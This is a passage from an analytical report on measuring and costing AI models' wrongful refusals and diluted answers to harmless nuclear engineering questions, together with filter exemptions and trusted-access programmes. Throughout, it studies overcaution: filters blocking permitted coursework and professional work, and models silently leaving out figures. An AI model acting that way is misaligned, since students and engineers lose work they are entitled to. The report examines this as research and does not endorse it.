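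*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction for the judge's errors becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because its denominator gets close to zero. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) gives a real example with 48 hand-labelled replies per condition. The correction shrank the difference between the two conditions from 11.3 percentage points to 3.2, with a plausible range of −14.6 to +19.7.

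The 85% figure may be too pessimistic for nuclear coursework, because Indira Saravanan and Fraser's judge had the harder task of sorting apparent refusals of harmful requests by their reasons. The three AI judges in BioTIER agreed on about 96% of replies, and many models scored nearly 100% on the harmless prompts, which would be impossible if the judges often mistook answers for refusals. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, however, when people disagreed with the judge, they usually thought the supposed refusal was really an answer, a mistake that inflates a low refusal rate. A team would have to measure its judge's errors on nuclear replies.

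It can also give the judge less to decide. Ordinary software can detect many filter blocks from their labels. For the other replies, a checklist replaces a vague question about dilution with a narrow one, such as whether the reply gives a figure near 13 MW. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, an AI judge that compared replies with a reference answer agreed with people 95% to 96% of the time. (It was a different model from the judge that sorted refusals, so the easier task may explain only part of the improvement.)

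People should then read every reply that the judge grades below complete (157 in the example) and a random sample of those it passes. The sample is needed because the judge would have missed one or two of the example's ten real refusals.

### How many questions are enough?

Fifteen questions per subject were enough in the 120-question probe of Claude Fable 5 because the filter blocked so much biology. Measuring rare refusals takes far more questions. If a model refuses none of 300 questions, its true refusal rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%, by the rule of three. Measuring a true rate of 1% to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 questions. A team needs about 2,300 questions per model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 1% refusal rate from a 2% rate.

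Diluted answers are probably more common than wrongful refusals, which makes them easier to measure. If a fifth of answers are diluted, about 250 questions are enough to estimate that share to within five percentage points.

These numbers apply to each field separately, so a team that wanted half-point precision in reactor physics, criticality safety, isotope production and dosimetry would need about 6,000 questions in total, probably more than volunteers will write. The team would do better to start with 300 in each field and add more where refusals appear.

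Questions from the same source also tend to resemble each other, so 50 problems from one lecturer are worth less than 50 from different lecturers. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect. Scores on 100 mathematics problems varied about three and a half times as much when the problems came from 10 templates as when they came from 100. The usual formula is

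effective number = number of questions ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

where m is the number of questions per source and ρ measures how alike the results within a source are. In Qiu's data, ρ was about 0.04 for coding tasks from the same software project and 0.74 for variants of the same mathematics problem. The table applies those two values to 1,500 nuclear questions.

| Where the 1,500 questions come from | Effective number if ρ = 0.037 | Effective number if ρ = 0.74 |
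|---|---|---|
| 1,500 sources, 1 question each | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 300 sources, 5 each | about 1,310 | about 380 |
| 30 sources, 50 each | about 530 | about 40 |

Fifty different questions from one course are probably more like the coding tasks, and fifty copies of one question with new numbers are more like the mathematics variants. These comparisons are rough, since Qiu found that ignoring the limited size of the source pool caused errors of 13% to 35% in the predicted spread.

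A nuclear team should therefore look for hundreds of contributors before asking any of them for more questions. The United States has only about 35 nuclear engineering programmes, so many contributors would have to come from physics departments, hospitals, companies and other countries.

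## How can a count of refusals be turned into a cost?

The total cost is the number of wrongful refusals multiplied by the average cost of each one to the user. The cost per refusal is hard to estimate because it depends on what the user does next, and there are no measurements of it for nuclear work. The dollar figures below are therefore illustrations, but they show which inputs would be most worth measuring.

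### The formula

For one group of users over a year,

cost = people × questions each × refusal rate × loss per refusal + loss from questions never asked − cost of errors avoided.

The refusal rate counts only wrongful refusals. The loss per refusal is

(value of the AI answer − value of the next best source) + cost of the time spent finding that source.

Suppose a model won't tell an engineer the delayed-neutron fraction for three-year-old fuel. If a handbook gives the same figure, the bracket is zero and the engineer loses only the time spent looking it up. If the handbook covers only fresh fuel, the engineer also ends up with a worse answer. The bracket can be negative if the engineer instead asks a colleague who knows more than the model.

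Diluted answers need a separate calculation, with their own rate and loss. Someone who doesn't notice a missing number spends no time looking for it, so the whole loss is in the bracket. Fallback to a weaker model adds no search time either, because that model's answer arrives automatically.

### Ten thousand students and twenty engineers

Every input in this example is invented. It assumes that the next best source is as good as the model, so the only loss is time.

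| | Students | One reactor company |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10,000 | 20 |
| Questions each per year | 600 | 12,500 |
| Wrongful refusals at 0.5% | 30,000 | 1,250 |
| Time lost per refusal | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Hours lost | 5,000 | 625 |
| Value of an hour | $25 | $100 |
| Total cost | $125,000 | $62,500 |
| Cost per person | $12.50 | $3,125 |
| Cost per refusal | $4.17 | $50 |

The engineers' 12,500 questions a year come to 50 per working day. Few people would type that many, but an agent can make 200 calls in a night.

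The students lose twice as much money in total and eight times as many hours, but each engineer loses 250 times as much money as each student. A student meets three refusals a year and loses half an hour, while an engineer loses 31 hours, or nearly four working days. A developer deciding whose refusals to fix first would choose the students based on total cost but the engineers based on cost per person.

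The ranking by total cost depends heavily on the assumptions. Each total is the product of its inputs, so the two groups tie if students need five minutes instead of ten, or if the company's refusal rate is 1%. With 3,060 students, roughly the 2022 US count for nuclear engineering, the students' total falls to about $38,000. Comparing them with a single company is also arbitrary. Ten such companies, as many as the Department of Energy chose for its pilot programme, would lose $625,000. If each refusal stopped an automated run and wasted two hours, one company would lose $250,000.

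Valuing time by wages treats one minute of an engineer's time as worth four minutes of a student's. If everyone's time is valued at $25 an hour, the company's loss drops to about $15,600. Each engineer still loses over 60 times as much as each student, so the ranking per person is much more reliable.

Wages are also a poor measure of a student's loss. Ten minutes cost $4.17 whether the student then learns why a reactor is controllable or gives up on the subject. That difference belongs in the bracket, but it has no good price.

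### Questions never asked and errors avoided

The cost should include unasked questions only if people dropped them for fear of a refusal. If each of the 20 engineers drops 20 such questions a year, and each answer would have been worth $50, the company loses another 400 × $50 = $20,000 a year.

Refusals also do some good, because some of the refused answers would have been wrong. Lijo (2026) argues in *Counting the Bandages* that the time AI saves has to be considered alongside the extra errors that end up in finished work. For refusals, this means comparing the errors left in work done using the model with those left in work done using the next best source, because people misread handbooks too.

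Suppose the model lets through one more error per 100 answers, and each error takes ten hours, or $1,000, to put right. The 1,650 questions that were refused or never asked would have produced 16.5 extra errors, costing $16,500. The company's total becomes

$62,500 + $20,000 − $16,500 = $66,000.

(The bracket must then use the value of a correct AI answer, or the sum counts the errors twice.)

Lijo also shows how to calculate when errors cancel the time saved. Here the threshold is 30 minutes ÷ 0.01 = 3,000 minutes, or 50 hours per error. If a typical error takes longer than that to fix, the company is better off if the AI refuses. A coursework mistake never takes that long to fix, but a mistake in a safety calculation already sent to the regulator might.

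A model can weigh these costs itself if it knows how likely it is to be right. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, score a correct answer as +1, a wrong one as −L, where L depends on the question, and an unnecessary refusal as −2, because the user has to get help elsewhere. A model should then answer if its chance of being right is at least

(L − 2) ÷ (1 + L).

If a mistake costs 10, an answer is worth giving when it has at least a 73% chance of being correct. That threshold would be 91% if unnecessary refusals cost nothing. A safeguard against weapons isn't based on this calculation, so any errors it prevents are incidental.

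### How much time does an answer save?

In a survey of 637 scientists, AI saved them nearly seven hours a week by their own account, according to Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*. That figure gives a rough check on the 30 minutes in the example. An engineer who sends 250 questions a week and saves seven hours gains

420 minutes ÷ 250 ≈ 1.7 minutes per question.

If a refusal cost only that much, the company would lose 35 hours a year, or $3,500 instead of $62,500.

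A refusal can waste more time than the answer would have saved. An AI agent may stop for the night, or an engineer may try four rewordings before opening a book. But in the example, each engineer loses 31 hours a year, about 9% of the time AI saves them, to refusals of 0.5% of their questions. That is possible only if the refused questions matter far more than the rest, or if each refusal disrupts other work. For a company whose questions are mostly routine agent calls, an estimate of $62,500 is probably too high.

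The estimate of seven hours may also be too high. Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. Of those who save time, 89% spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking the AI's output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. If the estimate doesn't subtract this checking time, the second group saves closer to five hours.

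An average also hides how unevenly AI saves people time. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 38,375 US adults and found that 9% of workers say AI saves them eight or more hours a week. Those workers account for over half of the hours saved, while 55% of workers don't use AI regularly. Losses from refusals are probably concentrated too. If two of the company's 20 engineers sent half the questions, each would lose about $15,600 a year and each of the others about $1,700.

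All these hours are people's own estimates, which can be badly wrong. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, ran three experiments with 2,691 people on short tasks such as arithmetic and summarising. In one, people expected AI to save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5 seconds, too little to distinguish from zero. On the easier tasks, it slowed people down by ten seconds.

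Nearly all of that error came from misjudging how long a task would take with AI. People predicted that a task would take 99 seconds without AI, close to the actual 94, but they predicted 43 seconds with AI when it took 86. A survey about refusals should therefore ask how long it took to get the answer elsewhere, not how much time the model would have saved. The tasks took less than five minutes, though, so people may be less accurate in estimating the time for a long shielding calculation.

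Clinicians' impressions can mislead in the same way. In *DR. INFO at the Point of Care* (2026), 28 physicians kept diaries about an AI assistant and agreed in 87.8% of entries that it saved time, but nobody timed the work. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a study that compared perceived and measured time savings. Of 252 physicians, 86.5% thought they were spending less time on documentation, but their perceptions had no overall link to the measured change.

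A survey about refusals could remove one source of bias by letting people report that a refusal had saved them time, for example because it sent them straight to a colleague who knew the answer. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) reports on a company survey in which the 412 respondents could similarly enter negative hours if an AI tool had slowed them down.

### Randomised access

The most direct way to measure the loss is an experiment. A developer could give half of its volunteers a model with the usual filter and the other half the same model with a filter that allows ordinary nuclear work. It would then compare how long each group takes to do the work and have experts check the results for errors without knowing which group produced them.

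Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, explains why such experiments are rare. The developer would have to answer risky requests that it normally refuses, and companies that use a model through someone else's interface can't adjust its refusals. Limiting the looser filter to questions with published answers would remove much of the risk, but only the developer could run the test.

The experiment would also have to be very large. In the example, an engineer loses 31 hours in a working year of 2,000, or 1.6%. If output varies between engineers by about 20%, a trial would need about 2,600 engineers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the loss. The two groups together would equal nearly a third of all US nuclear engineering jobs.

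Randomising individual questions would be much cheaper. Whenever the filter flagged a harmless question from a volunteer, the system would answer or refuse at random, and the volunteer would record how long it took to get a usable answer. If a refusal adds 30 minutes on average and the times have a standard deviation of an hour, about 64 questions in each group would be enough to detect the difference. This design can't capture questions that volunteers never ask, because every volunteer would still expect some refusals.

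The main bias in a refusal trial comes from who agrees to take part. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, found that more and more software developers declined to join its trial because they didn't want to work without AI (METR, 2026). METR thinks this probably made AI look less useful than it is. Engineers who depend heavily on a model might avoid a refusal trial for the same reason, which would make the measured loss too low. METR also had trouble measuring time spent on tasks when people ran several agents at once, as staff at a reactor company might.

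Even a well-run trial gives only an average. Lijo reanalysed an earlier METR trial with 246 programming tasks, in which AI slowed people down by 19% or 24%, depending on how the average is defined. AI could have helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks. A trial of refusals could similarly find an average loss of 30 minutes without showing whether most people lost half an hour or a few lost a day.

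### Before and after a filter changes

Outside researchers can study a change the developer has already made, such as Anthropic's August 2026 update to its biology filter. They would compare people whose questions the old filter often blocked with similar people it rarely affected, before and after the update.

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) applied this method to a 19-day period when export controls made Claude Fable 5 unavailable. It compared 297 programmers who had used Fable 5, most of whom switched to the weaker Opus 4.8, with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of proposed code changes accepted within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a plausible range from −1.4 to +4.3.

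This suggests that the bracketed term in the formula may be close to zero when the next best source is another strong model. But Hua's outcome could miss a loss of quality. More than 90% of the changes were already being accepted, which left little room for improvement, and in a sample the programmers had accepted 95% of the changes themselves. The programmers also knew that Fable 5 was gone, whereas a refusal can interrupt someone halfway through a job.

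Anything else that changes at the same time can bias a before-and-after study. Opus 5 became the fallback at about the same time as the August update, so the remaining fallbacks became less costly as well as rarer. Many students returned to their courses a few weeks later. A comparison group helps only if those other changes affect it equally.

People may also be slow to return to a model they have stopped using. Before the suspension, 82% of the Fable 5 group's code changes named that model, compared with only 27% in the two weeks after access returned. If nuclear engineers who have stopped using a model behave similarly, a study that ends soon after a filter update will miss part of the update's benefit.

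### Usage logs

A developer's records could show how many questions people ask and what they do after a refusal. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million scientific messages, an average of about 275 from each of 1,819 academics who had enrolled in a special ChatGPT plan. A similar count for nuclear engineers could replace the guess of 12,500 a year in the example.

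Kireyev shows how to estimate the effect of a refusal from such records without an experiment. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a question and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Comparing the refused questions with the answered ones shows whether a refusal made people less likely to send another message. Refusals lowered that likelihood by 3 to 17 percentage points in seven of the 13 combinations of model and user group with enough data, and had no clear effect in the other six.

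With one model, Koala-13b, people who got a refusal were 21 percentage points less likely to continue, but the gap fell to 3 points when Kireyev compared similar prompts. Most of the original gap arose because people who send risky prompts tend to leave early anyway. The comparison may still miss some differences between prompts, which is the method's main source of bias.

Whether a user sends another message is also a poor measure of loss. In one group of GPT-3.5 users, 78% of the non-empty messages sent after a refusal retried the request or pushed it further, so people who stayed were losing time as well. Someone who left may have found the answer in a textbook within a minute. The method also needs a model that is inconsistent, because if a classifier blocks the same plutonium question every time, there is no answered version to compare it with.

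To protect privacy, a developer could publish totals for large groups instead of the conversations themselves. Kireyev's main results cover only groups with at least 500 refusals. At a refusal rate of 0.5%, a group would have to ask 100,000 nuclear questions to reach that threshold. The 10,000 students in the example would do so in about six days, but the company would need nearly five months, so small companies might have to pool their data. The developer would also have to choose carefully which conversations to include. Codreanu and colleagues' analysis of 15 million Gemini interactions begins by removing educational ones, which would exclude the students.

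### Diaries

Diaries can record things that logs miss, including questions people decide not to ask. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) had ten frequent users in South Korea go without language models for four working days and write a diary entry whenever they wanted to use one. They went back to web search, which now felt laborious, and some postponed or dropped tasks. Several disliked asking other people for help, but two found it more useful than a model, so the bracket would be negative in their case.

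Losing every model for four days is much harsher than one refusal, after which most people can try another model. The volunteers were also heavy users, so their losses were probably larger than average. A diary can also distort how often something happens. Oh and colleagues asked for at least five entries a day and received 200, exactly the minimum for ten people over four days. A diary of refusals would be better if people could submit an empty page on days when nothing went wrong.

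### Willingness to pay

Researchers could also use a discrete choice experiment to estimate how much people would pay for fewer refusals. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) explains that people in these experiments choose repeatedly between imaginary options that differ in several ways, and their choices reveal how much they value each feature. An engineer might choose between paying $20 a month for an AI that refuses one harmless question in 200 and $30 a month for one that refuses one in 1,000.

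At about 1,040 questions a month, the more expensive subscription avoids roughly four refusals. An engineer who finds the two subscriptions equally attractive values avoiding each refusal at about $2.40, far below the $50 in the example. Either refusals cost less than the example assumes, or the engineer is ignoring lost time that the employer pays for. The employer might give a different figure.

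People may overstate what they would pay to avoid a refusal because they don't actually have to pay it. Their answers also depend on their income. A student with no lecturer and little money may lose more from a refusal than a well-paid engineer but offer much less to avoid it.

Asking people what they would pay to avoid diluted answers would probably underestimate the cost, because people pay to avoid problems they notice. In the chatbot experiment by Zheng and colleagues, participants' willingness to use a chatbot again correlated closely with how far it seemed to comply with the request. A diluted answer seems to comply, so a student might not offer any money to avoid it.

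## What would lower the cost, and when is it worth bearing?

Blocking harmless nuclear questions is justified if it prevents enough harm. Whether it does depends mainly on how much an answer would help someone build a weapon, which nobody has measured well. Detailed exemptions for ordinary work would probably help the most people. Looser safeguards for verified professionals would help some specialists, but no AI developer seems to advertise such a programme for nuclear engineers.

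### Reasons to accept false positives

A student who gets no answer about delayed neutrons loses ten minutes, but an answer that helped someone build a bomb could lead to the destruction of a city. When it launched Claude Fable 5, Anthropic used this kind of argument to defend blocking nearly all biology questions, writing that misuse "could potentially be catastrophic".

A second reason is that people can hide their intentions. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research, and that real research can look dangerous. For example, makers of live vaccines have to grow the germ they want to protect people against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came out of work on snake venom. Anthropic also cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably still run biological and chemical weapons programmes. People who work for a state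 can have genuine laboratories and credentials. Nuclear technology has the same problem, because a fuel company and a weapons programme can ask the same question about enrichment.

A filter can block questions that are very likely harmless as a "safety margin". Without one, it would have to classify every borderline request correctly, and attackers would look for its mistakes. With a margin, a small error usually blocks a harmless question rather than letting a harmful one through.

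Developers choose how wide to make the margin, and they can change it quickly. In TIME's 2025 article *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said the company was trying to "really narrowly target the most pernicious" misuses involving biological weapons. A year later it blocked almost the whole subject, because its models had become more useful to an attacker. If a developer decided the same about its models' nuclear skills, reactor engineers could lose access just as suddenly.

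### Would a nuclear filter protect anything?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and considers Anthropic's nuclear classifier "security theater". Khlaaf argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never saw nuclear secrets, the classifier has none to protect. If that is right, the classifier prevents nothing, and every false positive blocks a legitimate request for no benefit. The classifier may also make the public feel safer than it is.

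Claude can't recite a secret document it has never seen, but models now produce things that weren't in their training data. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% on a test of designing new proteins that bind to a target. Weapons design is probably harder to work out this way because it drew on secret experiments. But a model could also be dangerous without secrets, by organizing scattered public facts or finding out why a process isn't working.

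The National Nuclear Security Administration could compare Claude's answers with the real secrets during its year of testing. It then helped build the classifier, which suggests it saw some risk, though it may only have been taking precautions. It hasn't published its findings, so outsiders can't settle the disagreement.

Another objection is that information isn't the main obstacle to building a nuclear bomb. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which a chatbot can't supply. Making either takes specialised equipment, a great deal of money and usually years of work, which intelligence agencies and inspectors try to detect. Biology has no barrier quite like this, because a germ copies itself once someone has it. So the case for blocking biology questions applies less strongly to nuclear ones.

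But making the material is also an engineering problem that a model might help solve. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *AI is changing biological and nuclear risks; governance must change accordingly*, cite researchers' warnings that AI may eventually help countries or groups past the bottlenecks in building a bomb. Their "eventually" leaves open how much today's models help. They also warn of attacks on nuclear sites that combine hacking, physical force and false information, which could be a way to steal material.

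The difficulty of getting nuclear material therefore suggests that filters should focus on requests about making or stealing it and allow questions about ordinary neutron physics. It doesn't show that the filters are useless. Reactor physics students would benefit from this change, but enrichment companies and teachers of fuel-cycle courses would still get refusals.

### When blocking pays

Blocking a type of question pays when

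share of harmful requests × added chance of catastrophe per answered harmful request × harm > benefit lost on harmless requests.

The right-hand side is an average per request. The added chance is how much answering raises the chance compared with refusing, so it is close to zero if the person could get the same answer from a library or another model.

Suppose that one request in a million is harmful, a catastrophe costs $100 billion and each refusal of a harmless request costs $10. (All three numbers are illustrative.) Almost every request is harmless, so blocking them all costs about $10 per request. The break-even chance is

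$10 ÷ (0.000001 × $100 billion) = 0.0001, or one in 10,000.

Blocking everything is worthwhile only if answering 10,000 harmful requests would cause at least one extra catastrophe. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Break-even added chance |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 |
| A catastrophe costs $1 trillion | 1 in 100,000 |
| One request in 100,000 is harmful | 1 in 100,000 |
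| Each refusal costs $50, as for the engineers in the earlier example | 1 in 2,000 |
| A filter stops 94.8% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones | about 1 in 950,000 |

The last row makes the biggest difference. Suppose one in 1,000 people who ask harmful nuclear questions could ever get the material, and an answer would be decisive for one in 100 of those. The added chance is then one in 100,000. Blocking the whole subject would do more harm than it prevented, but the precise filter would be well worth having. The difficulty of getting material therefore weakens the case for a broad block much more than the case for a narrow one.

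The added chance of a catastrophe is the least known of these numbers. Researchers can measure what users lose when a model refuses, and developers can roughly estimate the harmful share from their records, but there are no past catastrophes caused by chatbots to count. Trials can measure only an early step toward one. Anthropic gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, and others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The internet is the right comparison, but someone with a better plan is still far from having a weapon. By one metric, Amazon found material uplift in the radiological domain but not the nuclear one. This is mild evidence that the added chance is small, and it comes from one company's models.

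Some people would reject the trade-off altogether. Herzog and colleagues present seven principles that followed a meeting of more than 100 experts at Asilomar, California, in April 2026. One requires AI to strengthen the barriers to nuclear and biological attack and "never erode" them. A strict reading could rule out a lecture on fission, so a developer that adopts the principle still has to decide how small a risk to ignore.

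### Exemptions written into the rules

Anthropic trains its biology classifier using a written set of rules, which it calls a constitution. The August update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% and relied on rewriting those rules to "carve out benign uses in detail".

A nuclear version could exempt delayed neutrons, decay heat, shielding, patient doses and the safe spacing of stored fuel. If a developer that blocked the whole subject cut its false positives by 85% and still caught every harmful request, the break-even chance would fall from one in 10,000 to about one in 67,000, making the remaining block easier to justify.

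Students and clinicians would gain most, because their questions are easy to describe in advance and the answers are public. People whose work is close to restricted topics would still face refusals. In the nuclear field, they would probably be engineers who deal with enrichment, reprocessing or plutonium solutions, just as Anthropic still restricts AI help with the work of some virologists, toxicologists and drug designers.

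The people who write the exemptions need to know what ordinary nuclear work involves. Herzog and colleagues want a standing forum in which AI developers and outside security experts decide together which capabilities need limits. Universities, national laboratories, governments and AI companies attended the Asilomar meeting. If the forum sets limits on nuclear questions, it should also include reactor engineers and medical physicists, who would notice a rule that blocked their daily work.

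### Notices, appeals and reviews

When a model refuses, a visible notice lets the user look elsewhere at once. This helps a student who has a textbook or an engineer whose software can switch models, but not someone with no other source. The notice also has to be accurate, unlike the cybersecurity warning that appeared when Fable 5.1 blocked the medical physicists' calculations. Precise notices help attackers find the filter's boundary, which gives developers a reason to keep them vague. But naming the subject and the model that answered would reveal much less than naming the phrase that triggered the filter.

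Filter notices don't help when a model's training leads it to dilute an answer, because no filter is triggered. The model would have to include a statement that it left something out.

Appeals suit people who keep getting the same refusal. In the earlier example, each engineer got about 62 wrongful refusals a year and lost 30 minutes to each. If an hour spent on one appeal removed a fifth of them, the engineer would save about six hours a year. A student who loses ten minutes to a refusal has no reason to spend ten more on an appeal form, and the homework is due before anyone reads the form. Appeals would therefore mostly correct the mistakes that affect professionals, and a developer that relied on them to find wrongful refusals would hear little from students.

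Reviewing several conversations together is easier on legitimate users than judging each one alone, provided that the system doesn't block anything first. A student's one alarming question looks like coursework when it is read with the rest of the term's questions. Criticality safety engineers could fare worse, because their conversations all mention plutonium and may look more suspicious together. A reviewer who knows the profession would recognize this pattern as ordinary work.

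Reviews also require the developer to access the conversations. Anthropic keeps data from its Mythos models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, which could be a problem for a company with secret reactor designs. Anthropic is developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which would run the automated checks on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. That would help companies with the staff to run such infrastructure, but probably do little for a startup without that staff.

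### The Life Sciences Verification Program

Trusted access gives verified users a model with looser safeguards. In the break-even rule, it lowers the share of requests that are harmful. If only one in 100 million requests from verified users is harmful, the break-even chance rises from one in 10,000 to one in 100, which makes blocking their questions very hard to justify.

A verified service could make matters worse for everyone who doesn't use it. If half of all harmless requests moved to the service and no harmful ones did, the harmful share of the remaining requests would double. The break-even chance would fall to one in 20,000, and a developer would have a better argument for strict filters on students.

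Anthropic's version for biology, the Life Sciences Verification Program, gives life science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that are "more permissive for biology-related work". Access opened in stages. When Fable 5 came out in June, Anthropic offered the less restricted Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). R&D World reported that by September selected US organisations could join the life sciences programme by invitation, and that Anthropic had developed it with the US government. Since November, Anthropic has invited life science researchers to apply. Access to Mythos still goes to vetted organisations, so a researcher working alone may need an employer's backing.

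How much members gain depends on their work. On a test of long scientific computing tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2, with its safeguards on, scored 74.6%. Most computational scientists would hardly notice the difference. Drug designers have much more to gain, because Fable restricts molecular design. They may not need Mythos, since Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 82.6% on the protein design test, only 2.5 percentage points below Mythos.

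Judging by its description, the programme partly covers nuclear medicine. A chemist trying to make a lutetium-177 drug leave the kidneys faster is doing life science research, and the programme should unlock molecular design. An isotope producer who separates lutetium from ytterbium has a weaker case, because that work is chemistry with no biology. A producer that also develops drugs could apply more easily.

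Looser biology safeguards may not help hospital physicists at all. Most of their questions are clinical, which Fable is now supposed to answer, and a dose calculation blocked by a cybersecurity filter would stay blocked. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program covers that filter, but it is meant for security teams.

### Is there a route for nuclear engineers?

No developer seems to advertise a verification programme for nuclear work. Anthropic's page for Mythos 5.2 lists two programmes, for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and OpenAI's published routes cover the same two fields. A national laboratory may have a private arrangement, but a startup that doesn't know such arrangements exist can't apply for one.

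A nuclear access programme may also give users little that they can't already get. Anthropic's strictest filters don't cover nuclear physics, and models answer most textbook questions. A programme would become urgent if a developer blocked the subject as broadly as Anthropic blocked biology. After that block, biologists waited about three months for an invitation-only programme and five months for open applications. Nuclear engineers, who are far fewer, might wait longer.

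Other offers for scientists are easy to confuse with trusted access. Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) announced 10,000 subscriptions, free or at $15 a month. According to Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists*, heads of research groups at accredited universities and nonprofit institutes can apply, including those in engineering, but companies can't. A professor of nuclear engineering would qualify for the cheaper subscription, but the offer includes nothing about looser safeguards. Anthropic also gives researchers free credits, but not access to unreleased models with them.

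OpenAI's rules for biologists suggest what a nuclear programme might require. *Trusted access for biology research* requires applicants to have a verifiable identity, an affiliation, authority to apply for their organisation and a research purpose that matches its mission. They must also be willing to supply more documents. The *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes access for select institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI, which considers their biosafety and security controls before admitting them.

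A five-person reactor company could meet the first set of conditions in an afternoon, because its founder has the authority to apply and its mission is plainly to design reactors. Proving that it has good security controls would take longer. Suppose the application took 40 hours at $100 an hour, or $4,000. At the earlier example's $3,125 per engineer, the company loses $15,625 a year to refusals, so access that halved them would pay for itself within about six months. At the lower estimate of 1.7 minutes per refusal, the company loses only about $900 a year, and applying would hardly be worthwhile.

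Undergraduates can prove their identity but usually lack the authority to apply on their university's behalf. A department could apply for a whole course, which would spread the work of applying over many students. The developer would have to accept teaching as a purpose, though, and OpenAI's biology programme is meant for research. Someone learning reactor physics on their own has no institution to name and would depend on exemptions in the ordinary filter.
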